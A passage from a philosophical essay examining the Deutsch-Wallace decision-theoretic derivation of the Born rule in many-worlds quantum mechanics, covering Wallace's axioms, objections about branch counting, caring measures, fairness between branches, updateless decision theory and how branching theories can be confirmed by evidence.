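In *Everettian Rationality*, Wallace (2002) argues that the many-worlds interpretation provides the missing support. If a measurement is an ordinary physical process, we can describe the same process in more than one way. For example, a magnetic field that turns a particle's spin could be the last stage of preparing the particle or the first stage of measuring it. Wallace justifies the swap by assuming Physicality, the principle that a game's value can't depend on which description we choose. Barnum and colleagues couldn't use this argument, because they treated measurement as a basic notion rather than a physical process.

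In the first version of his proof, Wallace keeps Deutsch's assumptions and explicitly states dominance, which Deutsch had used without saying so. Dominance rules out choosing a game that never pays more than another and sometimes pays less. Wallace also shows that the Born rule follows from dominance, Physicality and a stronger form of additivity, under which the price someone will pay for a bet doesn't depend on which other bets they already hold.

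But Physicality only covers two descriptions of one process. Wallace also needs Measurement Neutrality, which says that a rational agent is indifferent between different ways of measuring the same quantity on the same state for the same payments. This seemingly obvious principle rules out giving every branch equal weight. Suppose one device produces one up branch and one down branch, while another starts a random number generator whenever it finds up, and so produces a trillion up branches. Someone who counts branches would think a bet on up had even odds with the first device and was almost certain to win with the second.

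Measurement Neutrality also shows why the proof doesn't work for every interpretation of quantum mechanics. In de Broglie-Bohm theory, each particle has a definite position that the quantum state doesn't specify. Two experiments can be the same in every respect covered by Measurement Neutrality while the particle is in different places, and a bettor would care where it is.

Wallace himself warned in 2005 that a proof of the Born rule shouldn't take the principle for granted. He argued that physicists treat the state and the measured quantity as a complete description partly because, under the Born rule, the odds depend on nothing else. Greaves thinks the principle has no justification if branching involves no uncertainty.

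### The formal proof

Wallace's 2009 proof, which he also presented in a 2012 book, derives Measurement Neutrality instead of assuming it. It starts with axioms about which acts are available. The agent can give any reward in any branch, split a branch into parts of any chosen weights, erase the record of how a reward came about, and vary any act slightly. These axioms only require that the agent have enough options, while the remaining axioms restrict what it can prefer.

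| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Preferences rank all the available acts and are transitive | Circular preferences |
| Diachronic consistency | If the agent's future selves in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers it now | Conflicts between the agent and its future selves |
| Macrostate indifference | The agent doesn't care about microscopic details too fine to control | Preferring one arrangement of a device's atoms to another when both show the same result |
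| Branching indifference | The agent doesn't care about a split that changes no rewards | Counting branches |
| State supervenience | Preferences between acts depend only on the physical states they produce | Betting by an invented quantum state, or valuing one act differently under two descriptions |
| Solution continuity | A preference survives sufficiently small changes to the acts | Refusing to accept a terrible result at any weight, however small |

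The proof now handles weights of 2/3 and 1/3 without a side bet. Suppose act C gives a reward if a particle's spin is up, which has a weight of 2/3. Act D measures a particle with three equally weighted results and gives the same reward for two of them. By branching indifference, the agent's future self who gets the reward after C doesn't mind if their branch is split into equal halves. By diachronic consistency, the agent doesn't mind this in advance either. With this split, both acts lead to three branches of weight 1/3, two of which contain the reward. The two outcomes differ only in their records of what happened, and the agent is indifferent to erasing these. Both acts then produce the same physical state, so by state supervenience the agent must be indifferent between C and D.

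This works for irrational weights too, because any two acts that give a reward the same total weight can be split into matching branches. Suppose one act gives a reward in branches of weight 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives it in branches of weight 0.4 and 0.2. We can split each of the first act's reward branches in the ratio 2 to 1, and each of the second's in the ratio 5 to 1. Both acts then have matching reward branches, with weights of about 0.333, 0.167, 0.067 and 0.033. The agent therefore cares only about the total weight of each reward.

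Wallace then measures utilities as in the earlier example of the three holidays, with branch weights in place of the lottery's chances. Suppose the best reward has a utility of 1, the worst 0 and a third reward 0.6, and an act gives the best reward with weight 0.2, the third with weight 0.5 and the worst with weight 0.3. By diachronic consistency, the agent can replace the third reward with its equivalent, the best reward with weight 0.6 and the worst with weight 0.4. The best reward then has a total weight of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.5, which equals the act's expected utility.

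Wallace tests the axioms against rival rules, such as branch counting, which gives every branch equal weight. Consider a bet on spin that gives a reward worth *r* in the up branch. Under branch counting, the bet is worth *r*/2. If the winner then makes another measurement that splits the up branch in two, two of the three branches contain the reward, and the bet becomes worth 2*r*/3, although the winner doesn't care about the second measurement. A more basic problem is that decoherence doesn't determine how finely to divide the state into branches, so there is no exact number to count.

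The philosopher David Albert suggested, as a joke, that an agent should care more about branches where it is fatter, because there is more of it there. Diachronic consistency rules this out, because an agent who followed the rule would want its selves who win a bet to overeat and those who lose to diet, even though none of them cares about dieting.

Adam Elga raised the subtler case of a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in some branches and history in others. Wallace replies that if the student in a history branch still wants to switch to physics, the preferences violate diachronic consistency. If not, studying history because a random process chose it is a different reward from simply studying history. This resembles Savage's reply to Aumann about the man whose wife is ill, and it has a similar problem. If every circumstance creates a new reward,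 the agent can never receive the same reward in two branches, and the proof can't begin.

Another difficulty is that Wallace's use of decoherence to define branches may already rely on the Born rule, as Mandolesi (2018) notes in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*. Decoherence makes the interference between branches very small but doesn't remove it. If the only reason to ignore the remaining interference is that small amplitudes mean small probabilities, the argument is circular.

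### Why agents must agree

Savage's theorem gives each agent a probability function but doesn't require different agents to have the same one. Someone who bets as if an ordinary coin had a 99% chance of landing heads breaks none of his axioms. Most philosophers therefore add the principle that people who know the objective chance of an event should adopt it as their credence. Wallace points out that they assume this principle, whereas he can prove the corresponding claim about branch weights. Agents can have different utilities, but if they know that up has a weight of 2/3, they must all bet as if its probability were 2/3.

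In Wallace's 2005 proof, the extra agreement comes from a principle called Equivalence, which says that events of equal weight are equally likely. The proof's other requirements are weaker than the usual axioms and let agents disagree widely about probabilities. They require an agent's likelihood judgments to be transitive, at least one event to be considered possible, and an event to be considered more likely when it gains a further result, unless that result is certain not to happen. Adding Equivalence rules out all probabilities except those given by the Born rule.

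Equivalence would be absurd as a principle of rationality if only one result occurred, because someone who knew that result would bet on it whatever its weight. In the many-worlds interpretation both results occur, so there is no single result to know.

The agreement extends only to agents who know the weights. People who disagree about how an experimenter prepared a particle, or about whether the many-worlds interpretation is true, can still bet differently. So the proof fixes the weights of branches within one possible world, given its quantum state, but doesn't supply a prior over possible worlds.

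If the same reward could have a different utility in each branch, an outside observer could also redescribe the agent as in the umbrella table. Wallace's theorem, like Savage's, rules this out by giving each reward a single utility.

### Does Deutsch assume additivity?

*Summing to Uncertainty* (Zhang, 2026) renews the objection that Deutsch's proof assumes something about probability from the start. The objection concerns the kind of step that gave the banker an extra 14. If the value of a game is a weighted sum of its payments, adding 14 to every payment raises the value by 14 times the sum of the weights, which equals 14 only if the weights sum to 1. Zhang argues that requiring the weights to sum to 1 for every measurement amounts to assuming that probabilities are additive, meaning that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the separate probabilities when A and B exclude each other.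 Zhang considers this a probabilistic assumption that neither the rest of quantum mechanics nor the other usual assumptions can replace.

Zhang also shows that the symmetrical case alone does not establish the Born rule. Suppose the probabilities were proportional to the fourth powers of the amplitudes instead of their squares. Equal amplitudes would still give 1/2 each, but weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. For an isolated system with only two possible results, this rule satisfies Deutsch's stated assumptions. It fails once the experimenter can use further particles to split the heavier branch in two, because the three equal branches then give the first result a probability of 2/3 instead of 4/5. Zhang accepts that the Born rule is the only solution if enough further systems are available, and a quantum multiverse has plenty of particles to serve as those systems.

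Deutsch could reply that he stated openly that payments add up, and called his decision-theoretic assumptions substantive. An extra 14 in every branch is a payment the player is sure to get, so it raises the value by 14 whether or not that value is a weighted sum. That the weights sum to 1 therefore follows from the assumption about payments and needs no further assumption. This answers the charge of concealment, but much of the result still depends on additivity. Wallace conceded in 2002 that additivity and dominance already make an agent act on some set of probabilities, without any quantum mechanics. He also found additivity too strong an assumption except for small bets, because it would make it rational to bet a mortgage on a one-in-a-million chance of winning the GNP of Europe.

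Zhang also objects to Deutsch's treatment of irrational weights, arguing that amplitudes can't all rise or fall together when their squares must sum to 1. But the squeezing argument only moves weight from one branch to another, so the total stays the same.

Wallace's later proofs, which Zhang leaves for future work, answer the main objection better because they never add payments together. In the 2005 proof, the agent only ranks events by likelihood, and the weights are additive because squared amplitudes are. A critic could still object that this ranking doesn't require additive weights, since the squares of the weights would put events in the same order. Wallace prefers the weights because he defines probability as additive.

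The critic can't say this about the 2009 proof, which also covers acts with several different rewards. An agent who squared the total weight of each reward before adding up the utilities would break diachronic consistency. If that proof contains a hidden assumption of additivity, it is most likely in diachronic consistency, which lets the agent replace what happens in one branch without considering the others.

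## Do branch weights measure uncertainty or care, and does reason fix them?

Alice is about to measure the spin of a particle. She knows its quantum state and accepts the many-worlds interpretation, so she knows that she will split into one observer who sees "up" and another who sees "down". If the Deutsch-Wallace proof works, she should bet as though the branch weights were probabilities. But that doesn't settle whether the weights measure how unsure she should be about which result she will see, or how much each successor should matter to her when she is sure that both results will occur.

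Greaves and her opponents both assume that being the same person over time consists only of continuities, such as memory and physical causation, and that the physical facts settle all the mental ones. So no hidden fact makes one of the later observers the real Alice.

Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that Alice should still feel uncertain. She can't expect oblivion, because she survives in both branches. She also can't expect to be both observers at once, because they don't share a mind, and nobody knows what it would be like to anticipate seeing "up" and "down" together. The only remaining option is to expect to be exactly one of them, without knowing which.

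Greaves replies that Alice has nothing left to be uncertain about. In her view, "Alice will see up" is true if some later person who continues Alice's life sees "up". One such person sees "up" and another sees "down", so Alice should be certain that she will see "up" and certain that she will see "down", although no one will see both. Saunders could answer that Alice may be certain only of what all her successors see, and that no fact settles which result will be hers. But for Greaves, a person is uncertain only if she thinks there is a fact she doesn't know. Greaves thinks "Which one will I be?" is a bad question rather than one with an unknown answer, like asking where an electron is when it has no exact position.

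Wallace later tried to supply the missing fact. He borrowed an idea from the philosopher David Lewis and suggested that two people were there all along, sharing every moment until the split, so Alice can wonder which of them she is. Baker (2006), in *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, objects that before the split there is only one act of thinking, so the "I" in it can't refer to one of the two people rather than the other. He compares Alice to someone who will wake twice, with amnesia in between. That person can wonder on waking whether this is the first time, but not on the evening before. Given the shared assumptions, I think Greaves and Baker have the stronger case, because Wallace's proposal allows for uncertainty only by adopting a theory of persons that few people would hold for other reasons.

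### Caring about every successor

Greaves thinks branching can play the role of uncertainty in decision theory, which was designed for agents who don't know what will happen. An ordinary agent weighs the interests of several possible successors because she doesn't know which of them will be real, while Alice, who will branch, weighs them because they will all be real.

Suppose Alice hates olives and must decide whether to sign a form. If she signs, someone will force-feed olives to the successor who sees "up" and give chocolate to the one who sees "down". If she doesn't, neither gets anything. Let olives be worth −1 to her, chocolate 1 and nothing 0. If "down" has a weight of 2/3, signing is worth 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3, so she should sign. On Greaves's account, she signs because she cares twice as much about the successor who gets the chocolate. The other successor is just as real, but Greaves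 is willing to say there is less of her, and that more of Alice's future lies with the successor who gets the chocolate.

Baker accepts most of this but thinks Greaves is wrong to attach the care to Alice's successors. If a device kills Alice when the spin is up, and "up" has a weight of 1/2, she has no successor in that branch. The weights of her successors then add up to only 1/2, and the Born rule assigns the other half to nobody. Baker suggests that Alice should care about what happens in each branch, whether or not she is in it, much as people who write wills care about what happens after their deaths. Care of this kind looks much more like care for possible worlds, since neither depends on who will be Alice.

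The caring measure has a cost, which Greaves admits. Measurement Neutrality requires Alice to be indifferent between two ways of measuring the same spin. If she were merely unsure what she would see, she would have little reason to mind how the device worked. But someone who cares about all her successors might well care how many there are, or what proportion of them get chocolate, and two devices can seem to differ in this. Greaves thinks Measurement Neutrality is true but too doubtful to serve as a starting point. (Wallace's 2009 proof doesn't assume it, but an agent who cares about the number of her successors would reject his axiom of branching indifference for the same reason.)

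Greaves therefore accepts, as something close to a basic principle, that a rational agent cares about branches in proportion to their weights. She compares this to self-interest. If personal identity is only a matter of continuity, there may be no deeper reason for Alice to care about the person who will wake up in her bed tomorrow than that this is what self-interest is. Someone who doesn't care about his future isn't contradicting himself, though people like him tend to die out. Similarly, people who ignore branch weights tend to die out in branches with a lot of weight, but this will persuade only those who already think that heavy branches matter more.

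Her other argument is that rival rules are hard to state. Suppose Alice cares about each branch in proportion to the square of its weight. If two branches have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first gets about 69% of her care. If we instead describe the first branch as two branches of 0.3 each, their combined share drops to about 53%, although nothing physical has changed.

Greaves treats the Deutsch-Wallace proof as a check on coherence. The Born rule implies Measurement Neutrality, and Measurement Neutrality and the other axioms together imply the Born rule. Someone who accepts one can see that the other fits with it, but the proof gives someone who doubts both no independent reason to accept either.

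### Uncertainty after the split

The physicist Lev Vaidman described a case in which Alice really is uncertain. She goes to sleep before the measurement, and its result determines which of two identical rooms she wakes up in. Each room contains a sealed record of the result. When her two successors wake, each may know the whole state of the universe, but neither knows which room she is in. This is ordinary self-locating uncertainty, and Greaves accepts it.

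Vaidman postulates that branch weights give the probabilities of being in each room. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll try to derive this instead. They assume that an observer's credence about which of several identical observers she is shouldn't depend on the state of the rest of the universe, and combine this with a symmetry argument to get the Born rule.

To apply any of this to Alice before she falls asleep, we need a further principle. If she will rationally bet at certain odds when she wakes, and will learn nothing relevant in the meantime, she should bet at the same odds now. Greaves finds this principle reasonable but thinks it gives the wrong explanation. On Greaves's view, Alice signs the form because of what her successors will eat, not because they may be disoriented for a while. Baker points out that the principle fails altogether in the experiment with the deadly device, because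 anyone who wakes up has learned the result by being alive.

In *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, Baxter (2026) assigns probabilities before the split without claiming that Alice has a single future. Observers with each possible record of the result will exist afterward, but each of them will have exactly one record. Baxter postulates that squared amplitudes are the objective probabilities of these records. He doesn't try to derive this from the physics or from rational choice, and he points out that theories in which the quantum state collapses to a single result have to postulate their probabilities too.

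Baxter illustrates the idea with a card game in which a dealer shuffles four aces and deals one to each of four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 chance of getting it. He concedes that the players are already distinct before the deal, while Alice is still one person before the measurement, but he doesn't think the probabilities depend on this difference.

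Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes argued in 2026 that branch weights aren't probabilities unless something selects a branch. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 0.43 is not the probability of anything until somebody draws a marble. Baxter agrees that a proportion isn't automatically a probability, but says that his postulate supplies the missing step. Selection alone wouldn't determine the probabilities, because a process that picks one result could follow any probability law.

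This is a good answer to the demand for selection, but it doesn't identify anything Alice is ignorant of before the measurement. Baxter says Alice's uncertainty is about the different records her successors will have, rather than which successor she will be. Greaves could reply that Alice already knows about all those records. Even if Baxter is right to call the weights probabilities, Alice still has to decide whether chocolate for one person justifies olives for another, when both people will exist.

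Neither approach applies neatly to unconnected possible worlds. If all of them are real, an agent may not know which one she is in, like Alice when she wakes. But no earlier observer continued into each of these worlds, so Baxter's postulate has no one to apply to.

### Are there any branches to care about?

Baker's best-known objection is that the Deutsch-Wallace proof is circular. Mandolesi's worry about leftover interference is similar, but Baker traces the problem through the betting games. A game attaches payments to branches, so branches must exist before anyone can bet. Decoherence is meant to provide them, but it leaves the quantum state only very close to a clean sum of an "up" part and a "down" part. The exact state also contains two small terms in which the particle's surroundings don't match its spin.

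In a theory with collapse, we can ignore these terms because they are very unlikely to become real, but in the many-worlds interpretation they are already real. To ignore them there, we seem to need the principle that parts of the state with little weight are improbable or unimportant, which the proof was meant to establish. Baker thinks this problem also affects Greaves's view, because a principle about caring for branches has no clear meaning until we know what the branches are. Greaves allows in a footnote that we may need something like probability to justify neglecting branches with very low amplitudes.

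The philosopher Wayne Myrvold suggested a reply to Baker. Nobody can prepare a quantum state with perfect precision, so a useful theory must make nearly the same predictions for nearly identical states. A result with zero weight doesn't occur, so its probability is surely zero, and a result with a tiny weight should therefore have a probability close to zero. Baker answers that this is true of theories that make successful predictions, but the question is whether the many-worlds interpretation makes any. Under that interpretation, an event with even a tiny weight happens, unlike an event with zero weight.

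A defender could appeal to the physics instead. The Schrödinger equation never increases the distance between two quantum states, so a slight difference between the real state and the clean one can't grow into a large one, regardless of what anyone believes about probability. Baker responds that physicists treat nearby states as similar only because they give similar statistics. I don't find this decisive, since the same distance governs how the states evolve, but it shows that the proof needs some prior reason to treat small amplitudes as small effects.

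Baker also considers accepting the circularity. This is easier for someone who postulates the Born rule than for someone who claims to prove it. One can adopt the branches and their weights together as parts of one theory and ask whether the whole is coherent. Baxter adds that the branches' fuzzy edges needn't make their weights meaningless. A chair has an approximate mass even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to it.

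This problem doesn't arise when an agent spreads its care over unconnected worlds. Dai's possible worlds are separate programs, and Garrabrant's are separate mathematical structures. These worlds don't interfere with one another, so we can tell them apart without a weighting.

### Counting instead of weighing

If all of Alice's successors are equally real, perhaps she should count branches and care about each successor equally.

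Wallace's main answer is that the number of branches is not defined, even approximately, because decoherence does not determine how finely to divide the quantum state. Greaves adds that a slightly different division can change the number of branches enormously while leaving the total weight of each result almost the same, and that many of the interactions that cause branching depend on quantities that vary continuously, such as position.

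In *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper he may no longer endorse, Wallace also considers simpler universes with definite branches. He argues that if such a universe splits in two, with no weights to tell the branches apart, an agent should treat them as equally probable. But an agent who wanted as many successors as possible would, in practice, have to keep track of every radioactive decay that caused a split, although most would make no difference she could detect. She could also never finish evaluating an act, because it would keep affecting the number of branches for the lifetime of the universe.

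To argue that a rational goal must be one that somebody could pursue, Wallace imagines a man who says he wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. The man can do nothing to bring this about, so in practice he will choose his dates by other criteria, which more plausibly reflect his real desires. That seems right about how the man would behave, but it's less clear that he can't have the wish. The practical argument shows that counting branches would be a hopeless guide to action, but Wallace needs the physics to show that there is no number of branches to count.

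Defenders of branch counting have tried to make the number of branches definite. Baxter cites a 2026 proposal by the philosopher Jake Khawaja that ties the count to observations. If something like this works, Wallace can no longer dismiss counting as meaningless, but he can still ask why a further measurement that changes nobody's reward should change the value of a bet.

Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, describes another kind of equality that doesn't require a count. Alice could treat every result that occurs as having the same kind of claim on her, without dividing her concern into shares. This avoids Wallace's objection but isn't much help with the olives, because she would know that both successors have a claim and still not know whether to sign. Price admits that he has no complete policy and thinks we should take seriously the possibility that reason doesn't recommend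 any.

Counting fails for unconnected worlds because the lists are infinite and can be matched up in any ratio. But this failure doesn't support using weights, because physics supplies no equivalent of the squared amplitudes that Alice can use when she gives up counting branches. Someone who gives up counting possible worlds still has to decide what to use instead.

### Other weights

In an earlier set of comments, *Probability in the Everett World*, Price introduces an agent he calls Heretic. She agrees that a particle's state gives "up" and "down" weights of 1/2 each, but she makes decisions by applying the Born rule to a different state, which gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3. She does this systematically, so she is harder to dismiss than someone who makes up preferences case by case.

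Wallace's argument from erasing records applies to agents like Heretic. Once someone has erased all record of the spin, a game that gives a prize for "up" and a game that gives the same prize for "down" lead to the same physical state, so an agent who cares only about prizes should be indifferent between them. Heretic prefers the second game. Price thinks she can do so rationally, because she gives twice as much weight to the route by which that game delivers the prize. Anyone who says she ought to use the real state's weights is assuming the Born rule.

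I think Wallace's argument succeeds if Heretic cares only about prizes. Once the record is gone, nothing in the final state corresponds to her extra concern for one route. She could care about the route itself, but then she isn't the kind of agent Wallace described. Wallace's principle requires indifference only between options that produce the same total state. Price objects that it would also require an agent to be indifferent between winning and losing a bet, because both belong to one total state. But Alice chooses between whole games, so winning and losing aren't options the principle applies to.

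Price's more lasting challenge is to explain what would make the Born rule *correct* if we adopt it as a basic principle, as Greaves does. Saying that rational people follow it doesn't help unless we have some other account of why they should.

Albert's joking proposal to care more about branches where one is fatter raises the same problem, because it is easy to apply and refers to something physical. Diachronic consistency rules it out, but the physicist Adrian Kent denies that reason requires axioms like this. For example, someone might care mostly about how well his luckiest successor does, and it isn't obvious what mistake he would be making.

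Greaves reasonably replies to such objections that ordinary decision theory also requires more than consistency. Someone could rank lotteries in any order without contradicting himself, but we still call him irrational if his ranking breaks axioms that seem compelling and give sensible advice. This reply won't persuade Kent, though, if the quantum axioms seem less compelling to him once every prize and every loss is real.

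Alternative weights are much harder to rule out when the worlds are unconnected. Wallace's erasure argument requires two games that end in the same physical state. We can perhaps imagine this for two worlds that differ only in how a coin landed, but erasure can't turn a world with our laws of physics into one with different laws. Diachronic consistency doesn't rule out alternative weights either, because nobody in one possible world is a later version of somebody in another. A man who cares about worlds in proportion to how fat he is in them therefore need not have preferences that conflict over time.

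Garrabrant can accept all this, since he already concedes that nothing objective separates his weights from those of someone who believes in an orbiting teapot. Kent's objection is a problem for Wallace because Wallace claims that reason fixes the weights, which Garrabrant never claimed.

### Fairness between branches

All these disputes are about which weights to use. Price also asks why Alice should add up weighted utilities in the first place.

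Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to make a mirror copy of his left leg and attach it, and since the risks are small, he is happy to agree. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is now much less happy with the operation. He takes no comfort in being told that he will certainly be the one with two legs, or that the other ward is in a branch with very little weight.

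Price argues that in ordinary life we discount unlikely victims because we are confident that they won't exist. If an operation has a one in a million chance of leaving a patient legless, the legless patient is almost certainly imaginary. In the many-worlds interpretation he is certain to exist, however small his branch's weight. Greaves suggests that there is less of him, but Price can't see why our concern for someone should depend on *how much* he exists rather than on whether he is real.

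If Alice thinks of her successors as a group of people, she could use many other rules. For example, with two branches of equal weight, she might have to choose between giving each successor 10 and taking a gamble that gives one of them 30 and takes 5 from the other.

| How Alice judges an option | 10 and 10 | 30 and −5 | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the weighted sum | 10 | 12.5 | The gamble |
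| By the worst-off successor | 10 | −5 | The even split |
| By the best-off successor | 10 | 30 | The gamble |

Price thinks several such attitudes have some appeal. Alice might turn down a modest benefit for some successors if it would push any other below a certain level. She might also buy lottery tickets, accepting a small loss for most of her successors to ensure that one wins the jackpot.

Greaves answered him at a conference in 2007. She said that in problems of fair distribution, some of the people who stand to gain or lose are not the agent, whereas Alice's successors are all Alice. In this respect, branching resembles ordinary risk, where we happily accept a possible loss to ourselves for a possible gain.

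Price replies that decision theory has never depended on who benefits. People on their deathbeds make rational choices about a future they won't see. Suppose Price has to choose how to benefit a group of children and cares about them all equally. If he then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them, he may start to favor that child, but reason doesn't require him to. Baker's point about wills makes it harder for Greaves to resist this argument, because it removes the agent's survival from the caring measure.

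A better reply to Price uses diachronic consistency, which requires Alice to defer to her future selves when they all agree. Price asks whether it is better to leave seven children $1,000 each, or six of them $1,100 and the seventh $1,000. Many people would choose the first option because it is fair, although the second is worse for no one. Suppose the seven are Alice's successors in seven branches. If each cares only about her own branch, six would like the extra $100 and the seventh wouldn't mind. By choosing the equal split, Alice would deny six of them the extra money for the sake of a seventh who gains nothing from it.

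But her successors might share her concern for fairness. Each of the six would then turn down $100 because a counterpart in a branch she can never reach isn't getting it. That attitude is strange, but Alice and her successors would no longer disagree. So Wallace's axiom rules it out only if we assume that what a successor wants in her own branch doesn't depend on what happens in the others. I think Price is right that this is an assumption about what Alice values, and that she could value things differently without being confused.

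### Must care add up across possible worlds?

Ordinary decision theory has a similar assumption, the axiom of independence. If you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, when you get C in the remaining 70% of cases either way. The usual justification is that you will never get both A and C, so what you would have got otherwise shouldn't affect how much you like what you get.

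In a 2009 post on indexical uncertainty and the axiom of independence, Dai noticed that this justification fails when the 30% is the probability of being in one *place* rather than another. What happens in both places is real, so an agent may care about the combination. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. The first button gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, the second gives vaccine B, and the third gives A to the original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to be immune.

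Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. You and your copy will make the same choice.

| Button | If A works | If B works | Each person's chance of immunity | Chance that someone is immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | Both immune | Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Vaccine B | Neither | Both immune | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One of each | Original immune | Copy immune | 1/2 | 1 |

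The third button is clearly the best choice. But if you value each person's immunity separately and add the values, all three buttons are equally good. Getting vaccine A yourself has no fixed value, because its value depends on what the other person gets. Weighting the two people differently can't break the tie, since each has the same chance of immunity whichever button you press.

Dai contrasted this with uncertainty about possible worlds, where independence makes sense because only one world is actual. Later the same year he leaned towards the view that all possible worlds are real and that the weights measure care. On that view, A and C both happen, in different worlds, so the usual justification for independence no longer holds. Price's objection to Wallace therefore also applies to Dai and Garrabrant.

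How much an agent values one possible world could depend on what the others are like, even though the worlds can't affect each other. The lack of physical interaction is therefore not enough reason to value each world separately. For example, someone who shared Garrabrant's sympathy for discounting repeated copies of a good thing might value a happy world less if there were already many like it. Dai's updateless algorithm allows such preferences, since its builder can specify what the agent wants from all the programs together.

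Another defense of independence is that an agent that violates it will change its mind. The agent may plan to turn down a gain in one world for the sake of balance with another, then learn that it is in the first world, stop caring about the second and take the gain. This is a serious problem for an agent that updates. An updateless agent never stops caring about the second world, so it can carry out the plan. By giving up consequentialism, it can stay consistent over time whether or not it values the worlds together by summing their separate values.

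An updateless agent might rank policies by the outcome in the worst-off world, counting each dollar as one unit of utility. Such an agent refuses to pay in Nesov's game, because paying leaves the tails world with a loss of $100, while refusing leaves both worlds at zero. It would pay in the symmetric version, where paying leaves both worlds $9,900 ahead. In both games, it takes both worlds into account whatever it observes.

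No caring measure describes this agent. To explain its refusal in Nesov's game using fixed weights, we would have to give the heads world less than 1/101 of the total weight. But the agent would also refuse if Omega swapped heads and tails, and to explain that we would have to give the tails world less than 1/101.

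## Can evidence show that a distribution of care is wrong?

Dai and Greaves both put care where decision theory usually puts belief, but an agent learns from experience differently on their two views.

| | Updateless agent | Many-worlds agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the worlds are | Separate possible worlds, such as programs or mathematical structures | Branches of one quantum state, all within one possible world |
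| What fixes the weights | The agent's own values | Squared amplitudes |
| Where ordinary credence remains | Logic and mathematics, including how each program would run | Which physical theory is true, and which existing branch the agent is in |
| What learning does | Determines which part of its policy the agent carries out, and leaves the weights alone | Changes the agent's credences in physical theories |

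The last entry in the many-worlds column is the hardest to defend. An agent who becomes more confident in a physical theory must think her observations support it. It isn't obvious how any observation could support a theory on which everything happens.

### Why does a run of results support anything?

Most of the evidence for quantum mechanics is statistical. Experimenters repeat a measurement many times and compare the frequencies of the results with the Born rule's predictions. If only one result of each measurement occurs, a theory gains support when it gave a high chance to what happened. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible run of results occurs in some branch, including runs whose frequencies are far from those predictions.

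Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, separates this from the practical problem of how to act. The Deutsch-Wallace proof might show believers in many worlds how to bet without giving anyone a reason to become a believer. That would undermine Wallace's current case for many worlds, which is that no rival can yet reproduce all the empirical content of quantum mechanics.

Suppose Alice compares the many-worlds interpretation with a theory on which each measurement has a single result, up or down, with a chance of 1/2 each. The single-result theory gives any particular sequence of ten results a probability of 1/1,024. If she treats whatever she sees as something many worlds predicted with certainty, because it was bound to happen somewhere, ten measurements will multiply her odds on many worlds by 1,024, whatever the results. If she starts with a credence of one in a million, twenty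 measurements will raise it to just over a half.

Greaves calls this rule naive conditionalization and considers the result absurd. Alice also can't use the rule to choose between two many-worlds theories that allow the same results, because both predict every sequence with certainty. Anyone who gives the many-worlds interpretation even a tiny credence needs another rule, because under this one every experiment will raise that credence.

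### Credence between theories, care within them

In *Everett and evidence* (2008, published as a book chapter in 2010), Greaves and Myrvold offer a rule for updating credences that doesn't assume any branching theory is true. An agent has credences about which theory is true. Within each branching theory, she uses branch weights where she would otherwise use chances. When she sees results, she multiplies her credence in each theory by the weight or chance that theory gave them, then rescales her credences to sum to 1.

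Suppose Alice is considering two many-worlds theories about the particles from a certain source. The first gives "up" a weight of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.5. She measures ten particles and records the sequence of results, which contains eight ups and two downs. The first theory gives that exact sequence a weight of 0.9^8 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0043. The second gives it 0.5^10, or about 0.00098. The evidence therefore favors the first theory by a factor of about 4.4. If Alice began with a credence of 1/2 in each theory, her credence in the first is now about 0.82. Seven ups and three downs would have favored the second theory by a factor of about 2.

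The arithmetic would be the same if 0.9 and 0.5 were chances in a world with single results, as Greaves and Myrvold intend. Their method also works for someone with no particular theories in mind. If she thinks the order of the results doesn't matter, she will act as if "up" had some unknown weight, and her estimate of that weight will approach the frequency she observes.

To explain why Alice should multiply a credence by a degree of care, Greaves treats updating as a decision. Before the measurements, Alice chooses what each of her successors will believe after seeing each possible sequence. Her plan can't depend on which theory is true, because a successor who sees a given sequence will have the same evidence either way.

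Joyce's measure of error, the squared distance from the truth, shows how care can enter this decision. Suppose Alice wants her successors' credences to be accurate, and cares about each successor's accuracy in proportion to branch weight. Let *x* be the credence in the first theory that she plans for anyone who sees the sequence she later writes down. Her expected penalty for those successors is:

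½ × 0.0043 × (1 − *x*)² + ½ × 0.00098 × *x*²

This is smallest when *x* is about 0.82, the credence Greaves and Myrvold recommend. If she cared about her successors in some other way, the best plan would be different.

| How Alice treats the sequence | Number under the first theory | Number under the second theory | Effect on her odds for the first theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares by branch weight | 0.0043 | 0.00098 | Multiplied by 4.4 |
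| Cares equally about all 1,024 sequences | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | None |
| Cares by the square of branch weight | 0.00013 | 0.00098 | Divided by about 7 |

Someone who cares equally about every sequence learns nothing from the ten results, while someone who cares by the square of the weight takes them as evidence against the theory that Alice now favors. Neither has misread the data or miscalculated. The results bear on each person's credences in the theories but don't change their rule for caring. So someone with a bad rule will end up blaming the physical theories rather than the rule.

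David Albert objects to the whole approach. He argues that an agent like Alice bets to get the best payoffs in the branches she cares about most, which has nothing to do with guessing what will happen. Evidence normally counts for a theory because the theory helped us guess well. In defense of the approach, Greaves argues that the usual arguments for conditionalizing can be adapted to branching. She concedes that one of them, based on changing credences as little as the new information allows, is inconclusive there. She also assumes that Alice should care about branches according to their weight, so her defense can't persuade anyone who doubts that.

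### What would count against many worlds?

In *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*, Dawid and Thébault (2014) are willing to grant that the Deutsch-Wallace proof is valid, but they deny that it makes the many-worlds interpretation testable.

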